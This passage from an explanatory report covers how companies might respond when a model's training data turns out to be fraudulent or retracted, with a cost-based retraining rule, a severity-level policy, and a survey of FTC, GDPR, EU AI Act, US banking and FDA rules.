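|---|---|---|
| Harm if the owner only waits | $270,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of retraining now | $60,000 | $50 million |
| Better choice without a warning | Retrain now | Wait |
| Cost of the warning until the planned run | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm that remains with the warning | $27,000 | $24,000 |
| Best choice with a warning | Warn, then retrain on schedule | Warn, then retrain on schedule |

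Nobody will know h exactly, but the owner only needs to know whether it is above or below C/T. For the credit model without a warning, that threshold is about $670 a day. For the chatbot, it is about $417,000 a day, so even a very rough estimate of h is enough.

The chatbot's developer should add up the harm from all the false claims that retraining would remove. With 500 claims like the one about the supplement, waiting would cost $60 million, and retraining at $50 million would look worthwhile. Adding warnings to all 500 would reduce the total to $14.5 million, including the cost of the warnings. The calculation assumes that retraining removes every claim. If the developer has found only half of the copies and reviews that repeat the claims, the benefit could be much smaller.

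The rule lets whoever applies it leave out some of the harm, and better estimates won't fix that. A lender might count its own losses but not those of the sound businesses it refused, although they bear much of the harm. The estimate should include everyone the model affects.

The owner should withdraw the model until it is repaired if the daily harm it causes exceeds the daily value it adds over the best substitute. If a lender's model causes $3,000 of harm a day, and having loan officers make all the decisions instead would cost an extra $8,000 a day, the lender should keep the model running during the repair. An older version of the model, trained before the bad data arrived, might be a cheaper substitute.

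An owner should immediately withdraw a network trained on Piosenka's photographs. Nobody can show that it detects autism, so it has no known benefit to weigh against the harm.

### What a written policy needs

A company that works all this out only after a fraud becomes public will lose days deciding who is responsible. A written policy can settle most of these questions in advance.

The policy should name a person to receive notices, and a deputy. For a scientific model, the main source is the Retraction Watch database. For a financial model, companies' public notices are not enough because they leave out "little r" restatements. The policy should also give outsiders an address for reporting errors and require data suppliers to pass on corrections.

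Someone other than the manager of the next release should decide how serious each case is, since that manager has a reason to play problems down. The Federal Reserve calls this kind of independent criticism "effective challenge". It requires reviewers with enough expertise to find a fault and enough standing to get it fixed.

Severity levels save the team from having to calculate h for every notice. A company might use these:

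| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A plagiarised paper whose result still stands | Record the retraction and update the label at the next run |
| Moderate | A forged fossil | Add a warning and remove or correct the claim at the next run |
| Serious | Restated accounts that change lending decisions | Add a warning within a day and apply the decision rule within a week |
| Critical | A fabricated trial behind advice on drug doses | Disable answers on the subject the same day, then repair |

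The decision rule doesn't apply at the last level, because a team shouldn't be estimating costs while patients may be taking the wrong dose. Disabling one subject in a chatbot is also far less disruptive than withdrawing the whole chatbot.

Before repairing a model, the team should correct the test set, record how the faulty model performs on it, and write down what result would count as success. After the repair, the team should repeat the same questions and add reworded versions, questions that depend on the false claim, and questions about sound work on the same subject. It should run the tests again after any later fine-tuning, which can bring back facts the model had unlearned. A lender can also run past applications through the old and new versions of its model and compare the decisions to find applicants it may have wrongly refused.

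The policy should require a record that links each invalidated item to every model version trained on it. The record should include smaller models trained on an affected model's output, since they may have learned the same claim. Each entry should give the date of the notice, the repair made, the test results and whom the company has told.

Users need to know which versions were affected and when, and whether to recheck earlier answers. Companies that have built products on the model need the same information and a corrected version. The developer can replace the model for everyone if it runs on the developer's own servers, but if people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a warning and a new version. The warning usually goes on the model card, a page that describes the model. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models,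 in which only 44.2% of models had a card.

### Orders to delete a model

No law or guidance covered here was written for training data that later turns out to be fraudulent. The accuracy duty in EU data protection law and the data-quality duty in the EU's AI Act apply to false data, within limits. The others are relevant only because they show what regulators can order or how they expect companies to manage changes.

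The strongest remedy is deletion, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has required in cases of illegally collected data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete data it had illegally collected from Facebook users, along with any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from that data. A 2021 settlement gave the photo-app company Everalbum 90 days to delete models built on illegally collected user data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The purpose, according to the law review site Jotwell, is to stop companies from profiting from models trained on personal data they obtained wrongfully.

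That reasoning doesn't easily apply to fraudulent data. The companies in these cases were at fault for how they got the data, not for whether it was true. A developer who trained on a published trial in good faith has usually done nothing comparable, even if the trial was invented.

Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) compares model deletion to a product recall and argues that deletion often works badly because many companies control different parts of an AI system. A developer that deletes a model because its training data was fraudulent faces the same problem, since customers may still be running copies of the model or products built on it.

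The FTC may also be losing interest in the remedy. Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He did not rule them out, and he added that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem" (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

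### Accuracy and erasure in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty covers only information about identifiable people, so it could apply to a fabricated news story that accuses a real politician of a crime, but not to a forged fossil or a company's invented sales.

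It is less clear what the duty means for a trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, has addressed the related question of what should happen when a developer had no lawful basis for using personal data in training. According to the EDPB (2024), regulators can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. They can consider whether retraining would solve the problem, what it would cost, and how much risk people face.

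Those factors are close to the ones in the decision rule, but the regulator makes the judgment and will count harm that a company might ignore. The opinion doesn't analyse accuracy, so it is only a guide to how regulators might treat false data. According to the opinion, the GDPR also doesn't apply to operating a model if the developer can show that doing so involves no personal data.

Two of the board's other points would be useful in any policy. The board says a developer that erases data may have to notify the company that deploys the model. It also suggests waiting a reasonable period after collecting data before training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. The delay would also let some retractions arrive before training, but not many, because journals often take years to retract a paper.

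The EU has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but lawmakers had not adopted them as of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Developers must also keep track of where the data came from and manage how they update it and deal with its shortcomings.

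This rule comes closer than the others to covering fraudulent training data in general, since an invented record is plainly an error. But it applies only "to the best extent possible", so a developer could argue that nobody could have detected the fraud when the model was trained. Once a journal or company has announced the fraud, that argument no longer works for the next version, and the duty to manage updates suggests that developers can't ignore later corrections.

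If the fraud gives a provider reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. The provider can't wait for the next planned training run to save money.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old credit model without meeting these rules.

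Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training data that lists the web domains that supplied the most text. The list covers the top 10% of domains, or less for small companies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds that developers don't have to disclose individual works, and that the EU's AI Office won't check for them.

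Developers must update the summary when they train a model further on additional data. The Commission's FAQ doesn't mention updating it when old data proves false. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a summary. A developer could avoid the fine by publishing an accurate summary, even if it lists a dataset full of retracted papers.

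Developers of general-purpose models must also give companies that build on them up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. This duty is less prominent but may be more useful, because a tendency to repeat a fraudulent trial's findings seems to be a limitation those companies would want to know about, although the text doesn't mention such cases. Developers of most open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt from this duty, but must still provide the summary.

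### US guidance for banks and device makers

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued their guidance on model risk in April 2026, replacing a version from 2011. Much of it would help a bank respond to fraudulent training data, although it doesn't mention the problem. It describes keeping an inventory of models and finding out what data went into models bought from outside suppliers, who may refuse to share the details. It also allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before completing its checks, if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. This would help a lender that has had to retrain a model quickly.

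The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It covers credit models but excludes generative AI, such as a bank's chatbot. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew separate guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997 and announced plans to ask for information about how banks use AI.

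Medical devices raise the opposite problem, because a manufacturer may need permission before it can repair a model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way to avoid this for AI software. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that its guidance documents aren't legally enforceable.

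A manufacturer could try to include removing invalidated data in its plan. For a scanner that detects tumours, the plan might cover retraining without images from a withdrawn study, then testing on scans with confirmed diagnoses. The FDA would have to accept this as a suitable planned change. Without such a plan, the manufacturer might have to apply for permission to release the retrained version while the faulty one stayed in use, which would make it more urgent to warn doctors.

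### Developers' own policies

The EU's template for training-data summaries has a section on removing illegal content but doesn't require developers to describe how they handle false content. A developer can therefore complete it without explaining what happens when a journal retracts a paper in the training data.

The makers of research tools such as Elicit and Consensus have described how they screen out retracted papers. This screening affects which papers the tools find, but it doesn't commit anyone to repairing a model that has already learned a retracted claim.

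Customers can ask for a firmer commitment in a contract. Under the amended AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing what information and technical help the supplier will give. A lender could use that agreement to require the supplier to report invalidated training data within a fixed number of days of finding it.
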